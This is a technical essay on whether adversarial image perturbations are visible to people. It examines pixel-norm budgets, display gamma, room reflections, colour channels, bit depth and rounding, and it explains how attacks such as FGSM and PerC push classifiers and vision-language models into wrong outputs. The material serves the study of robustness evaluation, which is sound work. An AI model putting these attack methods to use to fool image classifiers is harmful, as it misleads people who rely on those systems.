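# How viewing distance, display gamma, bit depth and image upscaling affect whether adversarial perturbations are visible

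## What does a pixel budget leave out?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong output. The best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), uses a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, a neural network that names the object in a picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy calculated for each number in the image whether raising or lowering it slightly would push the network towards an error. They then changed every number by the same small amount in that direction, and GoogLeNet answered "gibbon". They called the added pattern imperceptibly small. Newer papers still introduce the subject this way. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) says that an image and its altered copy can look identical to the human eye.

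That is a claim about people looking at something. The number that researchers attach to it describes only the file.

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three code values, one each for red, green and blue, and each a whole number from 0 to 255. The budget, ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make to any colour channel of any pixel. Papers write a budget of eight code values as 8, as 8/255 or as 0.031, depending on whether they count in code values or rescale the range to run from 0 to 1. If δ is the list of all the changes, the rule is

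max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

and the left-hand side is the L-infinity norm of δ.

Suppose three grey pixels have code values 100, 150 and 252, and a budget of 8 lets an attack change each by at most 8. The first may end anywhere from 92 to 108, the second from 142 to 158, and the third from 244 to 255, since no code value can exceed 255. An attack that turns the row into 108, 142 and 255 is within budget, because its changes are +8, −8 and +3. An attack that raises only the middle pixel, to 159, exceeds the budget because it changes that pixel by 9. The other common measure, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which for the first attack is √(64 + 64 + 9) ≈ 11.7. A limit on the L2 norm therefore allows a larger change to one pixel if the changes to the others are small enough.

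If every stored value changes by the same amount, the L2 norm of the change is that amount times the square root of the number of values. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so changing each by 2 code values gives an L2 norm of about 3 on the 0-to-1 scale. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the same rough equivalence between an L-infinity budget of 2 code values and an L2 radius of 3.

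Neither norm depends on how the changes are arranged. Raising every pixel by 8 makes the picture slightly lighter. Raising and lowering alternate pixels by 8 adds a fine grain, and doing the same in blocks of ten pixels adds a coarse check pattern. The L-infinity norm is 8 in all three cases. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects to such norms partly because they weigh all pixels equally, although edges and conspicuous regions matter more to a viewer, and because they assign a large distance to a slight rotation that a person can hardly see.

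### Where 8/255 and 4/255 came from

Most tests of defences use one of two budgets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers said to withstand attack, sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs. Its L2 ranking for CIFAR-10 allows 0.5, or about 2.3 code values per channel if the attacker spreads the change evenly. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster training of robust classifiers, still uses 8/255, "similar to all previous works".

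Attacks on the newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, tend to use larger pixel budgets. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, use a budget of 16 by default and print sample images at 8. At 16, their attack succeeds on 60% of trials against GPT-6 Astra. At 4, every attack of this kind that they tried is weak against that model. An attacker therefore has a reason unrelated to human sight to prefer a larger budget.

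These budgets were also chosen with little reference to human vision. Goodfellow and colleagues set the panda's budget at a single code value, reasoning that an 8-bit file discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes that small. Two years later, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried budgets from 2 to 128 on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Even the smallest halved the classifier's accuracy under the simplest attack. They capped their further experiments at 16 because they judged that such perturbations look like slight noise "if perceived at all".

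The figure of 8 for CIFAR-10 owes much of its standing to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, whose 2017 paper *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made training on attacked images the standard defence. They write that the set of allowed changes should capture "perceptual similarity", and they leave better measures of it to future work. Their main text does not justify the choice of 8 in terms of perception. At that size, their network still classified 45.8% of the attacked images correctly under the strongest version of their own attack, so the figure was at least usable for comparing defences.

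The 4/255 limit was also chosen for a practical reason. Shafahi and colleagues used smaller budgets on ImageNet because they defended against untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer and are harder to resist than attacks that must produce one chosen answer. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) adopted their settings, including the 4/255 limit. The size of the budget strongly affects accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) reported that their best network classified 47% of attacked ImageNet pictures correctly at 4/255, while none of the three defences they compared reached 8% at 16/255.

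Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, examined how the field justified measuring attacks by a pixel norm. They found 27 papers that did so, each with more than 100 citations. Half used a pixel norm because other papers had. A fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, and the rest offered no justification.

Croce and colleagues use thresholds from the literature at which the true label should stay the same, but a picture can meet this criterion and still look plainly damaged. They nonetheless contrast norm-bounded perturbations with fog, blur and similar corruptions, which they call "not imperceptible", implying that a norm bound is enough to keep a change from being seen. Even the weaker criterion of keeping the label is not always met. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson,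 Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a small human study that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their label. *SORA* is a partial exception because it lowers ε to 3/255 for greyscale medical images to keep the change imperceptible and the label intact, but it reports no measurement to support that value.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether perturbations with a budget of 16 are visible, which shows how little can be inferred from the budget alone. Kurakin and colleagues thought such perturbations would look like slight noise at most. Qin and colleagues concluded that changes to ImageNet pictures at 16/255 were no longer imperceptible, because parts of other objects seemed to lie over the original. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes perturbations to CIFAR-10 images as barely detectable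 at 16 and visible above it. Zhao and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible at the same budget and support this with a small study of viewers.

The disagreement may come partly from differences in the perturbations themselves. Shafahi and colleagues show that attacks on robustly trained networks add features of the wrong class to the picture, while attacks on ordinary networks mostly add something like noise. The authors may also have used different screens, viewing distances and picture sizes. Kurakin, Qin and *Optimal Transport* report none of these details alongside their judgements, so nobody can tell how much each cause contributed.

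### From the file to the eye

Croce and colleagues used the same L-infinity limit of 4/255 for ImageNet classifiers with different input resolutions, because the limit applies to each value separately, however many there are. But the number of pixels can greatly affect what a person sees, because a screen shows pixels as patches of light with a physical size.

An attack might raise one grey pixel from code value 128 to 136 and lower its neighbour from 128 to 120. First, a program decodes the file. A lossless format such as PNG returns exactly 136 and 120, but JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, may return other values. Bit depth, the number of bits per channel, also matters at this step, because eight bits cannot represent a change smaller than one code value.

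Next the browser or image viewer sets how many device pixels, the physical pixels of the screen, each source pixel will cover. An image 32 pixels wide may be shown across 32 device pixels or upscaled to 640. On many dense laptop and phone screens, the browser uses four or nine device pixels for each source pixel even without a request to enlarge the image. Upscaling may repeat the source value or interpolate, which places intermediate values between 136 and 120. Colour management software, which converts the file's colours to those of the particular screen, can then shift and round both values, so that a gap of 16 becomes 15 or 17.

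The panel then turns the resulting pixel values into light, following a curve called display gamma. The light's luminance is the amount sent towards the eye, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength and measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). White paper under office lighting has a luminance of somewhat over 100 cd/m². On a screen with a white of 100 cd/m² that follows sRGB, the usual standard curve, the two grey pixels have luminances of about 24.6 and 18.8 cd/m². Bit depth matters again here, because a panel with fewer bits than the file must merge neighbouring levels or approximate the missing ones by mixing levels it can show.

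Room light then reflects off the screen and adds the same amount of light to every pixel. The difference between the two pixels stays the same, but vision relies mainly on relative differences. As Borji notes, people cannot judge the exact intensity of a pixel. The usual measure for a pattern of light and dark is Michelson contrast, the difference between the highest and lowest luminance divided by their sum. Black print on white paper has a contrast of about 0.9, and a faint watermark has perhaps 0.01. The two pixels have a contrast of 5.8/43.4, or 0.13, and a reflection of 5 cd/m² lowers it to 0.11.

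Finally, viewing distance sets the visual angle, the share of the visual field that an object takes up. One centimetre seen from 57 centimetres covers one degree, roughly the width of a little fingernail at arm's length. At twice the distance it covers half a degree, and the image of the two pixels on the retina shrinks in proportion. The eye's lens blurs that image slightly and the retina's light-sensitive cells sample it, which limits how fine a pattern the eye can detect.

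In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, deliberately without careful control of lighting, angle or distance. A large fraction still fooled the classifier. These errors show that the adversarial pattern survived printing and photographing, but not what a person holding the same sheet would have noticed.

### What the eye can pick up

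Whether a person notices a pattern depends on its contrast and how fine it is. Spatial frequency measures fineness in cycles per degree of visual field, where one cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe. A striped shirt with one cycle per centimetre has one cycle per degree when viewed from 57 centimetres and ten when viewed from 5.7 metres. At about 35 metres, the stripes reach about 60 cycles per degree and blend into an even grey.

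The contrast threshold is the lowest contrast at which a viewer detects a pattern at a stated rate, such as three trials out of four. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.005 means a sensitivity of 200.

People's sensitivity to contrast depends on spatial frequency, which measures how fine a pattern is. In good light, sensitivity peaks at a few cycles per degree, where many people detect contrasts of about half a percent. It falls gradually for coarser patterns, so a shadow that deepens slowly across a whole wall goes unnoticed at a contrast that would be obvious in stripes. It falls steeply for finer patterns, and at around 50 to 60 cycles per degree even pure black and white stripes merge. Sensitivity is lower on a dim screen. For patterns that differ only in colour, it falls off at much coarser detail, which matters because an attack may push red, green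 and blue in different directions. Sensitivity is usually measured with stripes on a plain background, and these measurements alone can't establish whether a given attack is visible, because the texture of a photograph can hide a perturbation that would stand out against a clear sky.

Suppose two people open the same CIFAR-10 file, in which an attack has raised and lowered the pixel values of alternate columns by 8. Both sit 57 centimetres from a monitor with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide. One views the image at its original size, so its 32 columns span 0.8 degrees and the stripes have a frequency of 20 cycles per degree, where contrast sensitivity has fallen steeply from its peak. The other enlarges the image tenfold by repeating pixels, which lowers the frequency to 2 cycles per degree, close to the peak. If one of them also has a brighter screen or a sunlit window behind the chair,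 the contrasts differ as well. The two people therefore receive different physical stimuli from the same file, with ε equal to 8 in both cases. How much can such stimuli differ, and which claims about visibility still hold when nobody has recorded the viewing conditions?

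## How much does a change of 8 code values alter the light on the screen?

The change in light depends on the starting grey, because screens do not emit light in proportion to code values. On a typical monitor, code value 128 gives about a fifth of the light of white, although it is half of 255. The sRGB curve, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard since 1999, describes how code values map to light. Software generally assumes it when a file names no other curve.

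To decode a grey pixel with code value C, first divide C by 255 to get V, a number between 0 and 1. The pixel's luminance Y, as a fraction of white's, is then

Y = V / 12.92, if V ≤ 0.04045

Y = ((V + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, if V > 0.04045

The International Color Consortium's registry entry, *sRGB*, gives the same curve in the other direction, from light to code. An earlier committee draft, the IEC's *Colour Management in Multimedia Systems* (1997), put the join between the straight and curved parts at 0.03928. This makes no difference to an 8-bit file, because code values 0 to 10 fall on the straight part and the rest on the curve with either number.

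An attack that raises and lowers alternate pixels of a flat grey of 128 by 8 produces the values 136 and 120 from the earlier example. By the formula, their Michelson contrast is

(0.2462 − 0.1878) / (0.2462 + 0.1878) = 0.0584 / 0.4340 ≈ 13.5%

White's luminance cancels out. The contrast is therefore the same on a dim screen as on a bright one, provided that the screen follows the curve exactly and no other light reaches the eye. The same calculation for a dark grey and a light one, on a screen with a white of 100 cd/m², gives:

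| Grey | Darker pixel (cd/m²) | Lighter pixel (cd/m²) | Difference (cd/m²) | Michelson contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ± 8 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 58.0% |
| 128 ± 8 | 18.8 | 24.6 | 5.8 | 13.5% |
| 240 ± 8 | 80.7 | 93.9 | 13.2 | 7.5% |

The pattern on light grey changes the light about twenty times as much as the pattern on dark grey, but has only about an eighth of the contrast.

### The case for counting in code values

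A budget that permits such different contrasts looks seriously flawed, but it has a good defence. People do not judge lightness in candelas, and contrast is an imperfect guide to it too, especially near black. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) has a standard scale for perceived lightness, L*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white:

L* = 116 × Y^(1/3) − 16, if Y > 0.008856

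L* = 903.3 × Y, if Y ≤ 0.008856

A surface with 18% of white's luminance has an L* of about 50, which fits the observation that it looks roughly half as bright.

Raising a grey of 128 by 8 code values increases its lightness (L*) from 53.6 to 56.7, a step of 3.1 units. The same rise adds 3.6 units to a grey of 16 and 2.8 to a grey of 240. The difference between the darker and lighter pixels of the ±8 pattern varies even less, at 6.1 units around 16, 6.3 around 128 and 5.6 around 240. The steps in lightness are therefore almost equal, even though the contrasts differ by a factor of nearly eight.

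This evenness comes from how engineers designed image coding. If files stored code values in proportion to light, a rise of 8 would increase L* by 6.7 at code value 16, 1.9 at 128 and 1.2 at 240. Poynton (1998) explains in *The rehabilitation of gamma* that this would waste codes at the light end and leave visible jumps between neighbouring codes at the dark end. A curved scale spaces the codes more evenly in lightness. In the cathode-ray tubes of the time, luminance rose roughly as the 2.5th power of the voltage, which is close to the inverse of the eye's lightness response. Engineers could therefore store pictures on a nearly perceptual scale and let the tube undo the coding. Poynton calls this match an "amazing, and fortunate, coincidence". He argues that the main purpose of gamma coding was always to make good use of a limited number of bits, and that correcting for the tube was secondary.

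*A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet*, the 1996 proposal for sRGB by Stokes, Anderson and colleagues, likewise describes the coded values as nearly perceptually uniform. An ε of 8 code values therefore limits the change in a grey pixel's lightness fairly evenly across the scale, to about 4 units of L*. A step of 8 code values changes lightness most at around code value 22, and a step up from pure black changes it by only 2.2 units.

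It is harder to say whether a step of that size is visible. Poynton gives the threshold of visibility as roughly one unit of L*, so a step of 8 would be about three thresholds. He also gives it as a luminance ratio of about 1%, which is stricter, because one unit of L* is a luminance change of 2.6% near white and more than 4% at mid-grey. A step of 8 on mid-grey raises luminance by 14%, which would be about fourteen thresholds under the 1% rule. L* is also a scale for areas large enough to judge as patches, and does not reflect how fine a pattern is. It supports the claim that a step of 8 is about the same change in lightness in shadows and highlights, but does not show that the change is small.

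The defence also assumes the particular viewing conditions specified in the standard. The reference display has a white of 80 cd/m² and, in the International Color Consortium's entry, a black of 0.2 cd/m². The image is surrounded on the screen by a grey of 16 cd/m², a fifth of white. The room is dim, with 64 lux falling on the screen and surroundings beyond it of about 4 cd/m². The IEC's draft adds veiling glare (reflected room light) equal to 1% of white. For a typical office, the draft lists 200 lux and 5% glare, but it still recommends encoding for the dim room, because allowing for that much glare in an 8-bit file would lose too much shadow detail.

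### What room light does to the dark greys

If reflected room light adds a luminance of R to every pixel, the contrast becomes

(L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min + 2R)

Reflected light reduces contrast most where the two luminances are small. For the pattern on code value 16, a reflection R of 1 cd/m² raises the luminances from 0.91 and 0.24 cd/m² to 1.91 and 1.24 cd/m², which lowers the contrast from 58% to 21%. The same reflection has almost no effect on the contrast of the pattern on the light grey.

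Rooms easily supply that much light. The display model in *ColorVideoVDP* (2024), a program that predicts how visible the differences between two images or videos are, estimates the reflection as

R = k × E / π

where E is the room light falling on the screen in lux and k is the screen's reflectivity. It gives typical values of k as 0.005 to 0.015 for matt screens and 0.01 to 0.05 for glossy ones. At 200 lux, a matt screen therefore reflects between 0.3 and 1 cd/m², and a glossy one between 0.6 and 3.2. At 1,000 lux, which a desk beside a window can easily reach, the glossy screen reflects between 3 and 16 cd/m². Old monitors could be worse. Stokes and colleagues reported that some cheap ones reflected up to 20% of the room's light, which at 200 lux comes to nearly 13 cd/m².

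The table gives contrast and lightness steps on a screen whose white is 100 cd/m². The L* figures assume that the viewer judges lightness against the screen's white, including the reflection.

| Reflected light | Contrast of ±8 at 16 / 128 / 240 | L* step of +8 at 16 / 128 / 240 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% / 13.5% / 7.5% | 3.6 / 3.1 / 2.8 |
| 1 cd/m² | 21.2% / 12.9% / 7.5% | 2.3 / 3.0 / 2.8 |
| 5 cd/m² | 6.0% / 10.9% / 7.1% | 1.0 / 2.7 / 2.6 |

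The dark grey has by far the highest contrast when the screen reflects no light, but the lowest when it reflects 5 cd/m². The part of an attack in a photograph's shadows could therefore be the easiest to see in a dark laboratory and the hardest to see in a bright office.

The 58% figure does not hold under the standard's reference conditions either. A glare of 1% is equivalent to 1 cd/m² on a 100 cd/m² screen, so the figure is already about 21% in the dim room for which the committee designed the curve. The 58% applies only to the light that an ideal screen emits in complete darkness. Pixel units are still partly defensible, because 5 cd/m² of reflected light shrinks the L* steps by less than 15% at mid-grey and above. The problem is mostly in the shadows, where a fixed pixel budget produces smaller L* steps as the room gets brighter.

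### Other curves, black levels and brighter screens

Many programs and monitors replace the sRGB formula with a simple power curve, Y = V^2.2, which fits it closely according to IEC's draft. Television uses a steeper curve with an exponent of 2.4. The choice of curve hardly matters in the middle of the range, but it matters near black, because a pure power curve lacks the straight part of the sRGB formula and puts the darkest codes much closer to zero. With white again at 100 cd/m², code value 8 gives 0.24 cd/m² under sRGB, 0.05 under the 2.2 curve and 0.02 under the 2.4 curve.

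Contrast on the dark grey consequently rises to 84% with an exponent of 2.2 and 87% with 2.4. This advantage disappears as soon as the room adds any appreciable light. The steeper curves produce higher ratios between very small amounts of light, and the reflection swamps them:

| Curve | Contrast at 16 ± 8, dark room | Contrast at 16 ± 8, with 1 cd/m² reflected | Contrast at 128 ± 8, dark room | Contrast at 240 ± 8, dark room |
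|---|---|---|---|---|
| sRGB | 58.0% | 21.2% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| Power 2.2 | 83.6% | 19.3% | 13.7% | 7.3% |
| Power 2.4 | 86.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 8.0% |
| Power 2.4, black raised to 0.1 cd/m² | 55.8% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 7.5% |

The last row follows *Rec. UIT-R BT.1886* (2011), the International Telecommunication Union's reference curve for flat television screens. Its formula is L = a(V + b)^2.4, with negative values of V + b counted as zero. The constants a and b depend on the screen's white and black levels. In the implementation by Colour, an open-source library for colour calculations, b raises the dark end of the curve so that a signal of zero gives the panel's actual black. With a black of 0.1 cd/m², a thousandth of white, the curve is very close to sRGB at all of these greys.

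Individual screens also deviate from the curve their makers intended. Stokes and colleagues cite Hewlett-Packard tests of many brands of computer monitor, which found an average exponent of 2.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. With exponents from 2.0 to 2.4, a pattern of ±8 on mid-grey has a contrast of 12.5% to 14.9%. Software caused larger differences. According to the same proposal, Macintosh computers of the time applied a correction that lowered the overall exponent to about 1.57, and Silicon Graphics workstations applied one that lowered it to about 1.29. The same pattern would have had a contrast of about 10% on the Macintosh computers and about 8% on the Silicon Graphics workstations.

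A panel's own black level reduces contrast much as reflected light does. Liquid-crystal screens leak some of their backlight, so code value 0 is never fully dark. *ColorVideoVDP* compresses the sRGB curve into the range between the screen's black and its peak before adding the reflection, and Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of model for augmented-reality displays in *LowPowAR*. Their monitor has a peak of 1,200 cd/m² and a black 2,000 times darker, which reduces the contrast of the dark pattern from 58% to 53% before any room light is added. On the sRGB reference display, white is only 400 times as bright as black. Its black level alone reduces the contrast to about 40%, and adding the standard's 1% of glare reduces it to 18%.

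Turning up the brightness does not help with leaked light, because the leak can grow in proportion to the picture. *CSS Color HDR Module Level 1*, a W3C draft standard for web pages, gives the example of a screen whose white rises from 80 to 160 cd/m² and whose black may rise from 0.2 to 0.4, leaving the ratio unchanged. A brighter screen does help against reflected light, which stays constant while the picture's own light grows. With 1 cd/m² of reflection and no leakage, the dark pattern has a contrast of 13% on a screen set to 50 cd/m², 21% at 100 and 40% at 400. Lilley (2018), in *[css-color-4] sRGB doesn't really use 80 cd/m^2 white luminance*, observed that real screens are often well above the sRGB standard's 80 cd/m². In a later comment, Lilley explained that the people who wrote the standard had little reason to worry about this, since they expected users to set brightness for comfort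 and treated all luminances as fractions of white.

Screen brightness also affects how easily the eye detects a pattern, even when the pattern's contrast stays constant. In *Streaming across viewing conditions*, Hammou, Krasula and colleagues (2026) showed people compressed video on two television screens, at an average luminance of 51 cd/m² and again at 5.6 cd/m², after dividing the video's luminance by eight. Viewers saw fewer compression faults in the dimmed version. Dividing every luminance by the same number leaves the Michelson contrast unchanged, apart from clipped highlights and any light from the room, so most of the loss must have come from the viewers' lower sensitivity on a dim screen. The faults were compression and scaling errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to adversarial patterns. The direction probably does, because it follows from how contrast sensitivity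 depends on luminance.

High dynamic range (HDR) modes make the light from a given code value even less predictable. HDR screens can show small highlights far brighter than ordinary white, for example at 1,000 cd/m². The W3C draft recommends placing the white of an ordinary picture at 203 cd/m² when it shares the screen with HDR material. If the system does this and otherwise follows the sRGB curve, contrasts in a dark room do not change, and with 1 cd/m² of reflected light the dark pattern keeps 31% of its contrast instead of 21%. But an HDR file may use a different curve, such as the common PQ curve, in which each code value stands for an absolute luminance of up to 10,000 cd/m². If an 8-bit file used PQ, code values 120 and 136 would stand for about 68 and 128 cd/m², a contrast of 30%, more than twice the sRGB figure. Most HDR screens also adjust the result to fit what they can display.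 The method varies by model, so *ColorVideoVDP* leaves this adjustment out.

### Which colour the attack changes

So far red, green and blue have moved together. Real attacks usually choose a direction for each channel separately, and the channels contribute very unequally to luminance. After decoding each channel with the sRGB curve, the luminance of a pixel is

Y = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

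A pattern of ±8 in all channels on mid-grey has a luminance contrast of 13.5%. If only the green channel carries the pattern, the contrast is 9.6%. Red alone gives 2.9% and blue alone 1.0%. All four patterns have an L-infinity norm of 8, and the three single-channel patterns also have equal L2 norms.

Changes in different channels can also partly cancel in luminance. Suppose an attack raises red and blue by 8 and lowers green by 8 in one pixel, then does the opposite in the next. Every stored value still changes by 8, but the luminance contrast falls from 13.5% to 5.8%. The pixels alternate between slightly magenta and slightly green. The eye may still detect this colour difference if the pattern is coarse enough, so luminance contrast alone understates the pattern's visibility.

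Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, built an attack on the imbalance between color channels. Their example is a small patch of saturated green, with code values of 15 for red, 240 for green and 15 for blue. Adding random changes of up to 15 to the green channel produces visible noise, while adding the same changes to the blue channel produces none that they could see. By the sRGB formulas, the green noise has a luminance contrast of about 14% between its extremes, and the blue noise less than 0.1%. The channel weights account for a factor of ten in this difference. The sRGB curve accounts for a further factor of nineteen, because the blue channel starts near black, where 15 code values add very little light. The blue noise would be much less well hidden on a mid-grey patch.

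The PerC attacks replace the usual pixel norm with CIEDE2000, a CIE formula that uses lightness, hue and strength of colour to estimate how different two colours look. One version, PerC-AL, checks at each step whether the current image fools the classifier. If it doesn't, the attack changes the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. If it does, the attack moves the image back towards the original to reduce the colour difference. After each step it rounds the result to valid 8-bit values, and at the end it keeps the successful image with the smallest total colour difference. Another version, PerC-C&W, uses CIEDE2000 in the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which normally minimises the L2 norm.

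Zhao, Liu and Larson tested the attacks against Inception v3, an image classifier from 2015, using 1,000 photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. Each attack had to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer, and all succeeded every time. The table gives the average results for the runs allowed the most computation. I-FGSM repeats the method behind the panda image, and DDN is another attack that keeps the L2 norm small. The last column is the published total colour difference divided by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, which gives a typical difference per pixel.

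| Attack | Largest change (code values) | L2 norm (0-to-1 scale) | Total colour difference | Typical difference per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1.6 | 2.51 | 318 | 1.06 |
| C&W | 8.5 | 0.92 | 114 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 7.6 | 0.82 | 112 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 15.6 | 1.22 | 68 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 17.0 | 1.13 | 57 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL's maximum change is more than twice DDN's, but its total colour difference is half as large. I-FGSM has by far the smallest maximum change, under two code values, but by far the greatest total colour difference, because it alters nearly every pixel. Ranking these attacks by L-infinity norm therefore almost exactly reverses their order by calculated colour difference.

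These results are good evidence that pixel norms and calculated colour differences can diverge, but weaker evidence about what people see. The new attacks minimise the same quantity used to score them, so lower scores were to be expected. Zhao, Liu and Larson report no test with viewers, and they describe some figures as "best viewed on screen" without specifying a screen, viewing distance or brightness. CIEDE2000 also compares images pixel by pixel, so it gives fine noise and a coarse blotch the same total if their individual pixel differences are the same. Zhao, Liu and Larson also acknowledge that in smooth areas with little colour, such as a grey wall, neither their perturbations nor conventional ones stay well hidden.

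### The brightening that a fine pattern leaves behind

If a ±8 pattern is too fine for the eye to resolve, its contrast no longer matters, but it can still change how bright the area looks. The eye averages the light from neighbouring pixels, and that average differs from the light a pixel would emit at their average code value. Stokes and colleagues mention this effect when discussing dithering, which simulates missing shades by mixing pixels of available ones. The colours mix in the eye in proportion to their light, so the screen's curve has little effect on the mixing.

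On mid-grey (128), a change of ±8 gives pixels at 120 and 136, whose luminances are 0.1878 and 0.2462 of white. Their average is 0.2170, compared with 0.2159 for an unchanged pixel. The blurred pattern is therefore 0.5% brighter than the grey it replaced, even though its code values still average 128. With ±16, the pixels at 112 and 144 average 0.2205, so the area becomes 2.1% brighter, equivalent to a uniform grey of about 129.3.

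The brightening occurs because the sRGB curve bends upwards, so a step up adds more light than an equal step down removes. On the curved part, a good approximation for the relative increase is

1.68 × (s / (V + 0.055))²

where s is the root-mean-square size of the changes on the 0-to-1 scale, and the upward and downward changes balance. Because s enters as a square, doubling the perturbation makes the brightening four times as large. An attack whose changes spread evenly between −8 and +8, instead of all reaching the limit, would brighten mid-grey by only about 0.2%.

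The shift is larger in the shadows than in the highlights. At ±8 it is 12% on a grey of 16, or 4% if room light adds 1 cd/m² to a 100 cd/m² screen, and less than 0.2% on a grey of 240. Poynton's rule sets the threshold of visibility at a 1% luminance ratio, which would put the mid-grey shift below threshold at ±8 and above it at ±16, though even at ±16 it is only half a unit of L*. A viewer would need something to compare either shift with to notice it. A whole photograph that is 2% brighter looks the same, but if an attack covers only half of a plain grey wall, the boundary between the halves might be visible even from too far away to see the pattern itself.

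## What difference does bit depth make?

The contrasts so far assume that an attack changes pixels by whole code values and that the screen shows every change. Either assumption can fail, because the file, the model's input and the panel each have their own bit depth. The file's bit depth sets the smallest change it can store, usually one code value. The model's input normally consists of 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can hold far smaller changes. The panel's bit depth sets how many levels of light each channel of a device pixel can produce, commonly 64, 256 or 1,024. An attack that works in memory can therefore disappear when the image is saved, and one that survives in the file can look different on the panel.

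### The panda's 0.007

Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed their panda image with an ε of 0.007, which their caption equates with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image "after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers". How many code values this is depends on the conversion. On a scale from 0 to 1, one code value is 1/255, or 0.0039, so 0.007 is 1.8 code values. On a scale from −1 to 1, one code value is 0.0078, so 0.007 is 0.9 code values, which fits the caption better.

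Later descriptions of the same picture differ from the earlier one. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the panda's perturbation is smaller than 1/255 of the range, so an 8-bit PNG file cannot store it. Goodfellow likewise wrote in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a KDnuggets post, that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit image used for publication.

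A change of 0.9 code values would survive ordinary rounding. A grey of 100 raised to 100.9 becomes 101, and one lowered to 99.1 becomes 99. Software that drops the fraction instead would store 100 and 99. Rounding to the nearest integer erases only changes smaller than half a code value. A change of 0.007 is that small only if the network's input range is more than about 3.6 units wide, in which case it would not match the smallest bit.

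Whether the published panda file changed matters because the panda is the standard illustration of an invisible attack. If the file did not change, the two pandas are the same picture, and their likeness is not evidence about human vision. If every pixel moved by one code value, the pictures do differ, and the claim that people can't see the difference could be wrong.

Other papers' budgets have the same ambiguity. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, found no standard way of converting pixels for a network. For the same network, Inception v3, one attack program scaled pixels to between −0.5 and 0.5, while the Keras software library scaled them to between −1 and 1. For other networks, Keras only subtracted an average and kept the original units. Another common method, standardisation, subtracts the average and then divides by the standard deviation,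 which for ImageNet is about 0.225 of the range.

| Scale of the model's input | Code values in ε = 0.007 | Code values in ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, or −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Standardised, deviation 0.225 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Average subtracted, original units | 0.007 | 0.031 |

A reader who takes 0.031 to mean 8/255 could be wrong by a factor of two or more. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a paper on attacks against classifiers of financial charts, avoids this problem by defining its budgets on the 0-to-1 scale and converting them for standardised inputs.

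Goodfellow and colleagues' larger budgets are also hard to interpret. They used 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The original pixels have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the range, so if the preprocessing only rescaled them, 0.1 corresponds to about 13 code values, rather than the 25.5 it would be on a 0-to-1 scale. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) fairly qualifies its description of their limit, listing it as determined by image precision "in theory".

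### How rounding changes an attack

Most attacks calculate with fractions of a code value, but saving the result as an image rounds each number to an integer. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, checked 25 conference papers on attacks and found that 88% proposed attacks whose outputs were not valid digital images. The pictures in such papers were rounded for publication, so a printed example that looks identical to the original may no longer fool the classifier.

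The panda method changes every value by the same amount, ε. If ε is below 0.5 code values, rounding restores the original image exactly. If it is between 0.5 and 1, rounding increases every change to a full code value, so an attack at 0.6 is stored at 1. Bonnet and colleagues calculated that when the size of the change varies from pixel to pixel, rounding tends to shrink perturbations with a root-mean-square size below about 0.28 code values and enlarge stronger ones. For much larger perturbations, rounding adds about 1/12 to the mean squared change, which is negligible at a budget of 8.

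Some people justify unrounded attacks by assuming the attacker can feed floating-point numbers straight into the model. Bonnet and colleagues object that an attacker normally has to upload a file, and that exploiting the program that reads the file would be a different kind of attack. They add that a defender could block most published attacks just by checking whether the input consists of integers.

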